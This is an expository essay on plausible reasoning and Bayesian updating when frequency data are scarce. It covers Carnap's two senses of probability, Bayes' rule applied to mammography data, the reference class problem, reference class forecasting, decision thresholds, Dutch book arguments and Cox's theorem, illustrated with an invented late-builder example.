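# Plausible Reasoning and Bayesian Updating When Frequency Data Are Scarce

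## Plausibility, probability and Bayes' rule

Plausible reasoning and Bayesian updating are two ways of judging how likely a claim is when the available facts do not settle it. In Bayesian updating, a person gives the claim a probability and revises it using a formula, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. Plausible reasoning involves no arithmetic, only rougher judgements, such as that a claim is likely, that one claim is more likely than another, or that a fact counts against a claim.

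Good statistics make such judgements much easier. A motor insurer with the records of a million drivers can count how many of them crashed last year. A juror has to reach a verdict without such records, and someone with a new business partner has to judge without them whether the partner will keep a promise. It helps to know that the word "probability" has two meanings before asking how such people should reason.

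### Frequency and credence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1955) wrote in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* that practically all scientists will agree that the word "probability" always means the same thing, but will give two different answers when asked what it means.

For most of them a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in a group in which something happens. On this reading, Carnap explains, saying that an American has a probability *p* of being in blood group A means that a fraction *p* of Americans are in it. Nobody needs to have observed the frequency. Carnap imagined a physicist who examines a new die, finds it a perfect and uniform cube, and gives the ace a probability of 1/6. The physicist means that a long enough run of throws would produce aces in that proportion, which would hold even if someone destroyed the die before the first throw.

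The other meaning concerns belief. Carnap's example is a juror who thinks the defendant is very probably innocent. The juror is not estimating a frequency, because the evidence may fit only this defendant, and even if it fitted several people, the juror would not know what share of them was innocent. Carnap called this "inductive probability", the degree to which it would be reasonable for someone to believe a hypothesis if they had certain evidence and no other relevant knowledge. He tied the number to betting, so that if the probability is 3/5, it would be unreasonable to bet on the hypothesis at odds higher than 3 to 2.

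A second die shows how much the meanings differ. One observer knows only that it is a regular cube. Another also knows that it carries a heavy load favouring one face, but not which face. A third knows that the load favours the ace. According to Carnap, the first two should both give the ace a probability of 1/6, and the third should give it more. The die has only one long-run frequency of aces, so the differing numbers must describe each observer's evidence rather than the die. The second observer's 1/6 is sensible as a degree of belief, because nothing in that observer's evidence favours any face over another. It would be absurd as a forecast of frequencies, because the observer knows the faces will not come up equally often.

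A person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, is now usually called their *credence*. Carnap's notion is a little stricter, because he meant the degree of belief that the evidence makes reasonable, which is the same for everyone who has that evidence. Two people can hold different credences on the same evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them must then be making a mistake.

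The belief meaning is the older one. Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 treatise was titled *Ars Conjectandi*, the art of conjecture, and Carnap read Pierre-Simon Laplace's great work of 1812 in the same spirit. In the 1920s, the statistician R. A. Fisher, the mathematician Richard von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed theories that defined probability as frequency. The economist John Maynard Keynes revived the older idea in 1921. Frank Ramsey developed a theory of probability as partial belief in *Truth and Probability*, but he was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that a frequency reading might serve science best. Carnap thought that science needed both concepts and that each camp was wrong only in what it denied about the other.

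People often base their credences on frequencies. Someone who knows that 40% of a population belongs to group A, and knows nothing else relevant about the next person through the door, has good reason for a credence of 0.4 that this person belongs to A. Basing a credence on a frequency is harder when nobody has counted, or when the count covers only a few cases.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same rule for learning from evidence holds on both readings. It bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 makes odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

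new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The old odds come from the *prior*, the probability a person gives the claim before considering this piece of evidence.

The derivation takes three lines. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E) × P(H | E), and it also equals P(H) × P(E | H). The same holds with not-H in place of H. Divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

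P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Breast cancer screening provides real frequencies to check this against. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers 458,175 screening examinations done at American clinics between 2011 and 2018 with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The researchers used cancer registries to find which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The number of false alarms in the table was calculated by subtraction from the counts they report.

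| | Radiologist flagged the image | Radiologist cleared it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within a year | 2,638 | 380 | 3,018 |
| No cancer within a year | 35,565 | 419,592 | 455,157 |
| Total | 38,203 | 419,972 | 458,175 |

Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of cancer are 3,018 to 455,157, or about 1 to 151. Radiologists flagged 87.4% of the examinations with cancer and 7.8% of those without. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 87.4 divided by 7.8, or about 11.2. Multiplying the odds by 11.2 gives about 1 to 13.5, a probability of 6.9%. The table gives the same figure without Bayes' rule, since 2,638 of the 38,203 flagged examinations involved cancer.

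The answer surprises people who take the test's 87% detection rate for the chance that a flagged woman has cancer. The 87% is the probability of a flag given cancer. The probability of cancer given a flag also depends on how rare the disease was to begin with. The same calculation applies to a clear result. Its likelihood ratio is 12.6 divided by 92.2, about 0.14, which lowers the odds of cancer from 1 in 151 to about 1 in 1,100.

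The odds can be updated again with later evidence. After further imaging, radiologists recommended a biopsy in 7,546 cases, and 2,429 of these involved cancer. They recommended a biopsy for 92% of the flagged examinations with cancer and 14% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6.4. Multiplying the odds after the flag, 1 to 13.5, by this ratio gives about 1 to 2.1, or a 32% probability of cancer. The ratio has to come from examinations that radiologists had already flagged, because only those cases remain in question.

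The prior matters as much as the evidence. Cancer was found in 409 of 100,970 examinations of women in their forties and in 683 of 65,153 examinations of women in their seventies. If the overall likelihood ratio of 11.2 applied at both ages, a flagged examination would imply a cancer probability of about 4% for a woman in her forties and nearly 11% for a woman in her seventies.

Each of these numbers is a frequency in a very large group. It is also a sensible credence for a woman who has just had a flagged result and knows nothing else that sets her apart from the others. Someone without a registry would have to estimate both the prior and the likelihood ratio by judgement. The multiplication would be the same, but the accuracy of the answer would depend on those two estimates.

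### Two meanings of "plausible"

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya used the word "plausible" for judgements without numbers. In the preface to *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, written in 1953, he contrasted plausible reasoning with demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in mathematical proofs. A proof is safe and final, but a new fact can upset any conclusion that rests on a lawyer's circumstantial evidence or a historian's documents. In his view, anything new that people learn about the world involves plausible reasoning. Even mathematicians depend on it, because they have to guess a theorem before they can prove it.

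Pólya thought that the standards of plausible reasoning were "fluid" and that no theory of it commanded the agreement that logic does. He saw it as a practical skill, which people learn by imitation and practice, of telling "a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable guess". He did find recurring patterns in it, but these determine less than Bayes' rule does. As Corfield (2001) explains in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, Pólya held that a new fact moves everybody's belief in the same direction, but by an amount that may differ from one person to the next. Two mathematicians with similar training might learn that a consequence of some conjecture is true, both find the conjecture more credible, and disagree about how much more.

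The American physicist E. T. Jaynes took many of his ideas from Pólya but used "plausibility" in a different sense. In the opening chapter of *Probability Theory* (2003), a policeman on an empty street at night hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is a thief. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the man might own the shop and, on his way home from a masquerade party without his key, be rescuing his stock after a passing lorry threw a stone through the window. The conclusion is still very convincing, and Jaynes wanted to know why some evidence of this kind makes a claim almost certain while other evidence barely changes its plausibility. Part of his answer is past experience. If every policeman met such a scene several times a night and the man always proved innocent,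 policemen would soon learn to ignore it.

Jaynes designed an idealised reasoner that assigns a real number, a "plausibility", to every proposition. He argued that a few requirements of consistency and common sense leave only one possible set of rules for handling these numbers, and that these are the rules of probability. In an earlier paper, *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, he stressed that the derivation makes no reference to frequencies. Plausibilities in Jaynes's sense therefore follow the same rules that credences should, including Bayes' rule. He was describing how one ought to reason, and he denied suggesting that the plausibilities in actual human minds have a unique numerical measure.

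The term "plausible reasoning" is still used in two senses. When Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, describes induction as "the logic of plausible reasoning", he means it in Jaynes's sense, in which a person's credences must satisfy Bayes' theorem to be consistent. In the ordinary sense, which is Pólya's, it means drawing uncertain conclusions from experience, analogy and arguments for and against, without calculating probabilities.

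### The standard and the calculation

Pólya's and Jaynes's views bear on two separate questions, so the two are not simply on opposite sides of a single dispute. The first question is whether probability theory is the right standard for uncertain belief, so that beliefs which break its rules are to that extent faulty. The second is whether a person making a decision should write down numbers and calculate with them. Someone can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other.

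Jaynes was as firm about the standard as anyone, yet in a passage that Corfield quotes he saw "little hope" of using Bayes' theorem to put numbers on the standing of rival scientific theories, because a working scientist's situation is too complicated. He also saw no need for it, since he thought scientists' common sense was adequate to the reasoning and their real difficulty was thinking up a better theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a similar line in the essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He regards the laws of probability as laws, not suggestions, but often too hard for people to compute, and he does not always advise making up a number and trusting the formula's result. He thinks someone with only a gut feeling of uncertainty should probably stay with the mental habits that work on gut feelings.

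By Carnap's account, Keynes accepted numerical probabilities in games of chance, where the possible cases are alike and easy to count. Elsewhere he thought we could at most say that one probability was higher than another, and sometimes not even that. For example, one might judge a couple's next child more likely to be a boy than a girl, but Keynes saw no way to compare the probability of a boy with the probability that General Electric shares would rise tomorrow.

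If probability theory is the standard but calculation is often infeasible, plausible reasoning looks like an approximation to it. Buntine (2013) develops this view formally in *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning*. He notes that a decision often requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below a fixed value, which a rough method can establish. Such a method becomes unsafe when the uncertainties are large, when the decision depends on a close comparison, or when small errors accumulate along a chain of inferences.

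Pólya once treated the two questions as one. Astronomers had found Neptune close to the spot predicted by applying Newton's theory of gravitation to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Pólya considered how much this should have raised a scientist's confidence in the theory. As Corfield tells it, he reckoned that a planet somewhere on the ecliptic, the circle on the sky near which the planets move, had a 1 in 180 chance of lying within a degree of the predicted place. He took this as the overall probability of the observation and divided the theory's starting probability by it. This gave an impossible probability above 1 unless the starting probability was below 1/180, which was far too low for a theory with Newton's record. He concluded that it was safer to do without numbers.

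Jaynes found the error. The 1/180 is the probability of finding the planet at the predicted spot if one knows only that there is another planet somewhere on the ecliptic. A scientist who already trusted Newton's theory would have expected it there, so the overall probability was high. The odds form of Bayes' rule avoids this error. Suppose the scientist gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 against that bare alternative, or odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 180, so the new odds are 1,620 to 1, and no probability exceeds 1. According to Jaynes, Pólya acknowledged the mistake, but the correction does not answer his other objections to using numbers, such as the difficulty of comparing very different kinds of evidence.

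### The builder

We can apply both methods to an invented example. A family must move into its house on 1 June, but a builder has to finish work there first. The builder finished four of six earlier jobs late. The family can book a temporary flat now. If it does not and the work is late, it will lose £1,500.

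## Looking for a reference class

The family's first step is to find cases like its own and count how they turned out. A group of similar cases used this way is called a *reference class*. The family is getting a new kitchen and can find three reference classes. The first is the 400 kitchens, by many different builders, in a trade survey invented for this example. The second is the builder's six earlier jobs, which we can suppose for simplicity were all kitchens. The third is the two of those six that were about the size of this one.

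| Reference class | Jobs | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens in the trade survey | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| This builder's earlier jobs | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| This builder's jobs of this size | 2 | 2 | 100% |

All three counts are correct, and the family's kitchen has something in common with every job in the table, but the family still needs to know which figure applies.

### Venn's problem and Reichenbach's rule

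The English logician John Venn discussed what philosophers now call the *reference class problem* in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a life insurer who wants to know the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer matches Alice in every way, so the insurer has to group her with people who differ from her in some respect. The insurer can do this in many ways, which lead to different death rates.

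In 1935, the frequency theorist Hans Reichenbach proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Williamson, 2022, *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*). For a man of 21 with tuberculosis, this means using the figures for 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, not those for all 21-year-olds.

The rule is sensible because a narrower class takes more of the known facts into account. But each added detail also leaves fewer cases to count, so the statistics soon become unreliable. The narrowest class in the table contains only two kitchens, both late, which is too little evidence to treat a late finish as certain. If each of the builder's jobs independently had a 40% chance of running late, both of his larger jobs would still be late 16% of the time, and at least four of his six jobs would be late about 18% of the time.

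Statisticians describe this kind of uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The interval runs from about 35% to 45% for the survey, from 22% to 96% for the six jobs and from 16% to 100% for the two larger jobs. Reichenbach's rule gives no cut-off between reliable and unreliable intervals.

Thorn points out in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that the narrowest class containing an object contains nothing else, so any frequency in that class must be 0 or 1. If we always used the narrowest class, we would have no useful statistics. To avoid this, the American philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed stating each frequency as a range. A narrow class then takes precedence over a broad one only if the broad class's range does not fit inside the narrow class's range. Suppose that 25% of Californians have degrees, and all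 we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% do. Kyburg would use 25% for a southern Californian.

By the same rule, the family should use the survey, because its range fits inside both of the builder's ranges. This avoids treating a late finish as certain, but it ignores the builder's own record, and four late jobs out of six should have some influence. Thorn argues on other grounds that Kyburg's condition allows some inferences it should block. To get a figure that reflects both the survey and the builder's record, the family needs a way to combine a small sample with a prior.

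Choosing the narrowest class also doesn't work when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn imagines a neighbour's dachshund. He knows that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years, and he treats a dachshund as both, but he has no figures for small boarhounds. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases. Thorn finds it reasonable to put the probability that the dog lives at least twelve years between 40% and 60%. The statistics don't guarantee this, since small boarhounds could in principle live longer or die younger than either group as a whole.

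Roth and Tolbert discuss another overlap, in a version of a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid for admission. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, and the probability that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him with the whole crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert see no basis for choosing among these, but the counts happen to settle the question. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if nobody belonged to both groups. Only ten people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both, must have paid. This is a reason to check what several classes imply together before picking one of them.

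### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that each of the main interpretations of probability faces a version of the reference class problem. In his view, people who think of probabilities as credences do not escape the problem, even though it looks like a fault in the frequency theory.

The classical interpretation defines a probability as a share of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how one divides the possibilities. The logical interpretation, which includes Carnap's inductive probability, requires someone to choose the body of evidence. The propensity interpretation defines a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so someone must decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up.

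Hájek argues that the subjective interpretation, which takes probabilities to be credences, either gives no advice or needs a reference class. Permissive subjectivists ask only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. They need no reference class, but they accept a 5% credence that the kitchen will be late as readily as a 95% one. Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide a decision. Stricter subjectivists add that credences should match known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies to use.

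A natural reply is that Bayesians advise people to use everything they know, and a person has only one total body of evidence, so there seems to be no choice of class left to make. Williamson tests this reply with an example. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. If we do not know whether Cheesewright, who is 21, has tuberculosis, Reichenbach's rule gives a credence of 17% that he will develop a cough. If we learn that he has it, the rule gives 97%. If we learn that he does not, the narrowest class with statistics is still 21-year-olds, so the rule gives 17% again.

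These three answers do not fit together. Under Bayesian updating, a person's credence before some news must equal the average of the credences that would follow each possible piece of news, weighted by how probable each piece is. Write *s* for the credence that Cheesewright has tuberculosis:

0.17 = 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*)

The only solution is *s* = 0, so the answers are consistent only for someone who is certain that he is free of tuberculosis.

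The easiest figure to give up is the 17% chance of a cough for a Cheesewright without tuberculosis. If 1% of 21-year-olds have the disease, the rate of coughs among the rest must be about 16.2% for the whole group to average 17%. Williamson objects that this correction makes any statistic too easy to undermine. A critic can always truthfully say that Cheesewright lacks some factor that raises the rate, so the 17% no longer applies as it stands.

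In the tuberculosis case the correction is small, less than one percentage point, because the disease is rare. But if nobody knows how common or how strong the missing factors are, the size of the correction depends on the person's prior. A Bayesian can average over every class that Cheesewright might belong to, but Williamson points out that the result can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on the credences used in the average.

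Hájek's argument therefore holds with a qualification. Using all the evidence removes the choice between classes, but it moves the difficulty into the prior, which frequencies no longer settle. Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something, though he conceded that a person still has to work out which conditions to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) contains a similar reply to Fuller, who had recommended interpreting the probabilities of individual cases as credences. That interpretation leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain those credences.

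Thorn is less pessimistic. He complains that people who consider the problem decisive usually only describe it, and says that Hájek's doubts about inferring single probabilities from frequencies depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account. Better rules might well settle many cases. In the builder's case, the rules so far exclude certainty but don't determine how far above 40% the family's estimate should be.

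### Many predictions at once

An insurer or a hospital can settle disagreements in a way the family cannot, because it makes thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two statistical models, each of which gives every patient a probability of readmission within twelve weeks. In every group the hospital has thought to examine, such as patients over seventy, each model's average prediction is close to the share of patients who were readmitted. Computer scientists call a model *multicalibrated* if this holds for a whole list of groups. Even so, the two models may give very different probabilities for many individual patients, and the hospital might use those probabilities to decide who gets free home visits from a nurse.

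Roth and Tolbert propose making a new reference class out of the patients on whom the models differ. Suppose model A gives 1,000 patients a much higher probability of returning to the hospital than model B does, with averages of 50% and 30%. The hospital looks up how many patients of this kind came back. If 45% did, model B was badly wrong about them, and if 30% did, model A was. If 40% did, both were wrong by ten points. No result can be close to both averages, so at least one model must be wrong about this group.

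The hospital then shifts the failed model's predictions for this group towards the observed rate. It does the same for patients to whom model B gives the higher probability. Each correction lowers the model's *Brier score*, the mean squared error of its probability forecasts. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. For models with a Brier score of 0.1 or less at the start, Roth and Tolbert estimate that 34,000 records would be enough to bring the predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence. Their calculation omits a constant factor, so this number is only a rough guide to the scale. The number of records needed does not grow with the amount of detail recorded about each patient, even though more detail makes ordinary reference classes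 smaller.

The corrections don't establish the probability for a single patient, because they depend on comparing predictions with a rate, and one patient has only an outcome. Alice could be among the 5% on whom the models still differ. Even if the models agree about her, the agreement comes from tests on groups, and a different pair of models might give her a different probability. The family has the same problem with its prediction for one kitchen, and it has far fewer than 34,000 records.

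### Reference class forecasting

Project planners have turned the search for similar cases into a standard procedure called *reference class forecasting*. It goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people tend to take an "inside view" of their plans. They focus on the project's details, neglect how similar projects turned out, and end up too optimistic. The remedy is an "outside view" that starts from the record of similar projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg applied the idea to roads and railways, and the British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003.

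*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam) divides the procedure into four steps. The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, finds how far each one's actual cost or duration departed from its original estimate, and works out how often the error exceeded any given size. The planner then raises the new estimate enough to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level.

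For example, suppose ten past projects exceeded their estimates by 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80%. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun adds 10% to the new estimate, because five of the ten projects would have stayed within that margin. A planner who accepts only a 20% chance adds 30%. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, contrasts this method with the traditional habit of adding an arbitrary fixed allowance, often 10%.

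The best-known evidence comes from British transport projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines 39 large projects that the government approved after the method became compulsory. Their costs exceeded the estimates by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. Planners had set budgets that should have been sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. The paper also covers 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws uncertain costs at random. Their budgets should have been sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them.

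The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the method's effect. The earlier review was not limited to transport, and the American projects overran by only about 8% without the method, although their planners had allowed a larger safety margin. The comparison of the two countries' success rates is better evidence, but British and American projects may differ in other ways. Park counted only completed projects, and only the cost increases that came after approval. One British project cost 58% less than its estimate and another cost 176% more, so even a well-chosen class leaves a planner very uncertain about any one project.

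Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with important exceptions. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but statistical methods based on the detailed estimates did better afterwards. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no strong reason to adopt it, because existing forecasts were good. In a study of 57 World Bank hydropower projects, using the method would have prevented some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, without improving the overall economic result.

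*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used real project data to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final outcome from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, it had this advantage only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

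Servranckx and colleagues asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make two projects alike, then tested the six best properties on 52 real projects. Classes that matched on one property improved duration forecasts by 2.2 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 1.1 points. With five matching properties the gains rose to 6.9 and 3.8 points, and with six they fell to 6.6 and 3.2. With so few projects, the small drop from five properties to six could easily be chance. In a fuller paper, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), they warn that each added property makes the classes smaller and the results less reliable. Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes therefore has some empirical support, but only while enough cases remain.

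Critics also dispute the theory behind the method. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the work of Peter Love and others, who attribute overruns more to complexity and unavoidable uncertainty than to biased estimators. If they are right, the corrections may still improve the average forecast, but they will not explain why projects overrun. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a budget that officials drew up with the method, treats all attempts to eliminate bias as futile, because estimators cannot produce a useful estimate without bias. Even if that conclusion is wrong, a person must still decide which past projects belong in the class.

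### Signs of a bad reference class

A class may be too small, too loose, or tailored to a conclusion that somebody already wanted.

A quick way to check whether a reference class is large enough is to imagine one more case with the opposite result. One punctual job would leave the survey's late rate at 40%, but it would lower the builder's overall late rate from 67% to 57% and his late rate on jobs of this size from 100% to 67%. A class is too small to rely on by itself if a single case can change its rate that much.

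A reference class is too broad when it leaves out relevant information the person already has. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she may have judged the odds by race. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she could have told from his clothes that he was not an attendant.

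You can check whether a class is too loose by splitting it by a known feature and seeing whether the frequency changes. If the trade survey recorded the size of each job, and large kitchens were late far more often than small ones, the family should stop using the overall 40%. Widely scattered outcomes, like those of the British transport projects, are a weaker sign of looseness, because the scatter may come from unpredictable events that no finer division would have separated.

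Thorn gives an extreme example of a tailored class: Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost no dog in it reaches twelve, but it can't help us predict whether Flint will, because that outcome was used to define the class. Real examples are less blatant. The builder might say that two of his late jobs shouldn't count because a supplier let him down. He would be removing them because they were late, unless he also removed the punctual jobs with supplier trouble and could show that this supplier isn't involved in the new kitchen. Planners can also avoid an unwelcome record by insisting that their project is unlike any other. Some events really are without precedent, though, and people may reasonably disagree about whether any class fits them.

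The best protection is to write down the classes and the reasons for choosing them before looking up the results, and then to report every figure. For the builder, this means reporting all three lines of the table, even though the last contains only two jobs. Of the other two, the survey is a loose match because it mixes this builder with many others, while his own record is a closer match but small. The family has good reason to think the probability of a late kitchen is 40% or more, but they cannot tell from the table alone how much more.

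## Deciding whether the question needs a number

The family has to decide whether to book the flat. A precise probability that the kitchen will be finished late is worth working out only if it could change that decision.

### The decision threshold

A booked flat costs the same whether or not the kitchen is late. Without one, the family loses nothing if the builder finishes on time and £1,500 if he doesn't. If the probability of a late finish is *p*, going without the flat costs £1,500 × *p* on average. The family should therefore book when

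*p* > price of the flat / £1,500

The fraction on the right is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the better choice changes from one action to another.

Suppose the flat costs £300, which puts the threshold at 20%. The late rates in the three reference classes were 40%, 67% and 100%, all well above it. Knowing that he is often late is enough to tell the family it should book, and working out whether the true figure is nearer 45% or 70% would not change the decision.

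If the flat costs £900, it is worth booking only if the chance of a late finish is above 60%. That chance is 40% based on the trade survey and 67% based on the builder's own record, so the two reference classes lead to different decisions. Calling a late finish "likely" doesn't help, because the word fits both 55% and 65%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Price of flat | Threshold | Better choice if *p* is 40% | Better choice if *p* is 67% |
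|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | 20% | Book (£300 better on average) | Book (£700 better) |
| £900 | 60% | Don't book (£300 better) | Book (£100 better) |

Choosing wrongly costs the family, on average, £1,500 times the distance between the probability and the threshold. If the probability is really 58% and the family books at £900, it ends up only £30 worse off on average than with the better choice. A number is therefore most useful when the family's plausible estimates extend far to both sides of the threshold, and refining an estimate that is already close to the threshold helps little.

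The rule treats every pound as equally important. If an unexpected bill for £1,500 would leave the family unable to pay its mortgage, the family should book at a lower probability than the rule gives.

Many Bayesians would call this test incomplete, because they think a rational person has a credence that the kitchen will be late whether or not any decision depends on it. Three well-known arguments support their view.

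### The Dutch book argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in *Truth and Probability*, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that the kitchen will be late and 0.5 that it will be on time. He should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is late, and 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is on time. If he buys both, he spends £1.10 and gets back £1, because exactly one ticket will pay. If his credences were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, a bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from him for 90p and be sure of collecting £1.

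Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. A person's credences match the prices at which they would buy or sell bets.
2. If those prices break the rules of probability, someone can make a Dutch book out of them.
3. A person with such prices is therefore open to a certain loss.
4. Anyone open to a certain loss in this way is irrational.

The second step is a theorem, but the argument also needs its converse, that prices obeying the rules never allow a Dutch book. Without it, obeying the rules might not protect anyone from certain loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse independently in 1955. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning by showing that anyone who plans to revise their credences by a rule other than Bayesian updating can lose for certain on bets made before and after the evidence arrives.

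One objection is that a person can refuse to bet. Another is that prices which allow a certain loss also allow a certain gain, if the person meets a generous bookmaker. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Many defenders therefore treat the bookmaker as an illustration. They say the man's fault is that he values the same thing at two different prices, since holding both tickets is the same as holding £1.

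This version still needs an assumption about combining bets. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to make both. Defenders can avoid this example by measuring prizes by their value to the person rather than in money, but they then need a theory of value as well as a theory of belief.

The first step, which matters most to the family, assumes that a person has a single price at which they would either buy or sell. A cautious person might pay up to 40p for the ticket on a late kitchen, refuse to sell one for less than 67p, and do nothing at prices in between. Hájek reports that the statistician C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that people with separate buying and selling prices can avoid certain loss even though their prices break the rules of probability. In the extreme case, someone who never pays anything for a £1 ticket and never sells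 one for less than £1 cannot lose money.

The Dutch book argument therefore gives people who already have exact credences and are willing to bet on them a good reason to make those credences consistent, but no reason to have exact credences in the first place. It also doesn't determine whether the family's figure should be 5% or 95%, as long as the probability of an on-time finish brings the total to 100%.

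### Cox's theorem

Jaynes didn't want to rest probability theory on gambling. His claim that consistency and common sense leave only one set of rules for plausible reasoning depends on a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay critical of the theorem, gives its three assumptions in a version by the philosopher Mark Colyvan:

1. A degree of belief is a real number.
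2. The degree of belief in "not A" depends only on the degree of belief in A.
3. The degree of belief in "A and B" depends only on the degree of belief in B and the degree of belief in A given B.

Write F for the rule in the third assumption, which combines two degrees of belief into one. A person can build up a belief in "A and B and C" by combining A with B and then adding C, or by combining B with C and then adding A. Both routes lead to the same claim, so they must give the same answer:

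F(F(*x*, *y*), *z*) = F(*x*, F(*y*, *z*))

Cox showed that, given some smoothness conditions, for any rule with this property one can rescale the degrees of belief so that F(*x*, *y*) = *xy*. A similar argument from the second assumption leads to a scale on which the degrees of belief in A and "not A" add up to 1. The rest of ordinary probability theory follows, including Bayes' rule.

As the forum essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out, Cox's original theorem doesn't cover even the roll of a six-sided die, because it needs degrees of belief that fill a continuous range and a die supplies only a few. Later versions repair this gap with further assumptions. The essay's broader complaint is that someone can satisfy all of Cox's assumptions and still be hopelessly wrong. It argues that consistency matters less in a reasoner than approaching the truth as evidence accumulates and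 being well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

Critics mostly reject the first assumption. If every degree of belief is a real number, then any two claims are either equally plausible or one is more plausible than the other. Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to the theorem, considers this assumption arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesians and their rivals. He notes that Jaynes defended it on pragmatic grounds.

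Keynes had rejected it 25 years before Cox's paper, because he thought that some probabilities cannot be compared. He drew probabilities as points on several paths running from impossibility to certainty, in a diagram that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in its *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Points on the same path can be compared, but points on separate paths often can't. In *A Treatise on Probability* he considered someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He thought there might be no right answer about which sign should prevail, and that it would be reasonable to decide on a whim rather than keep deliberating.

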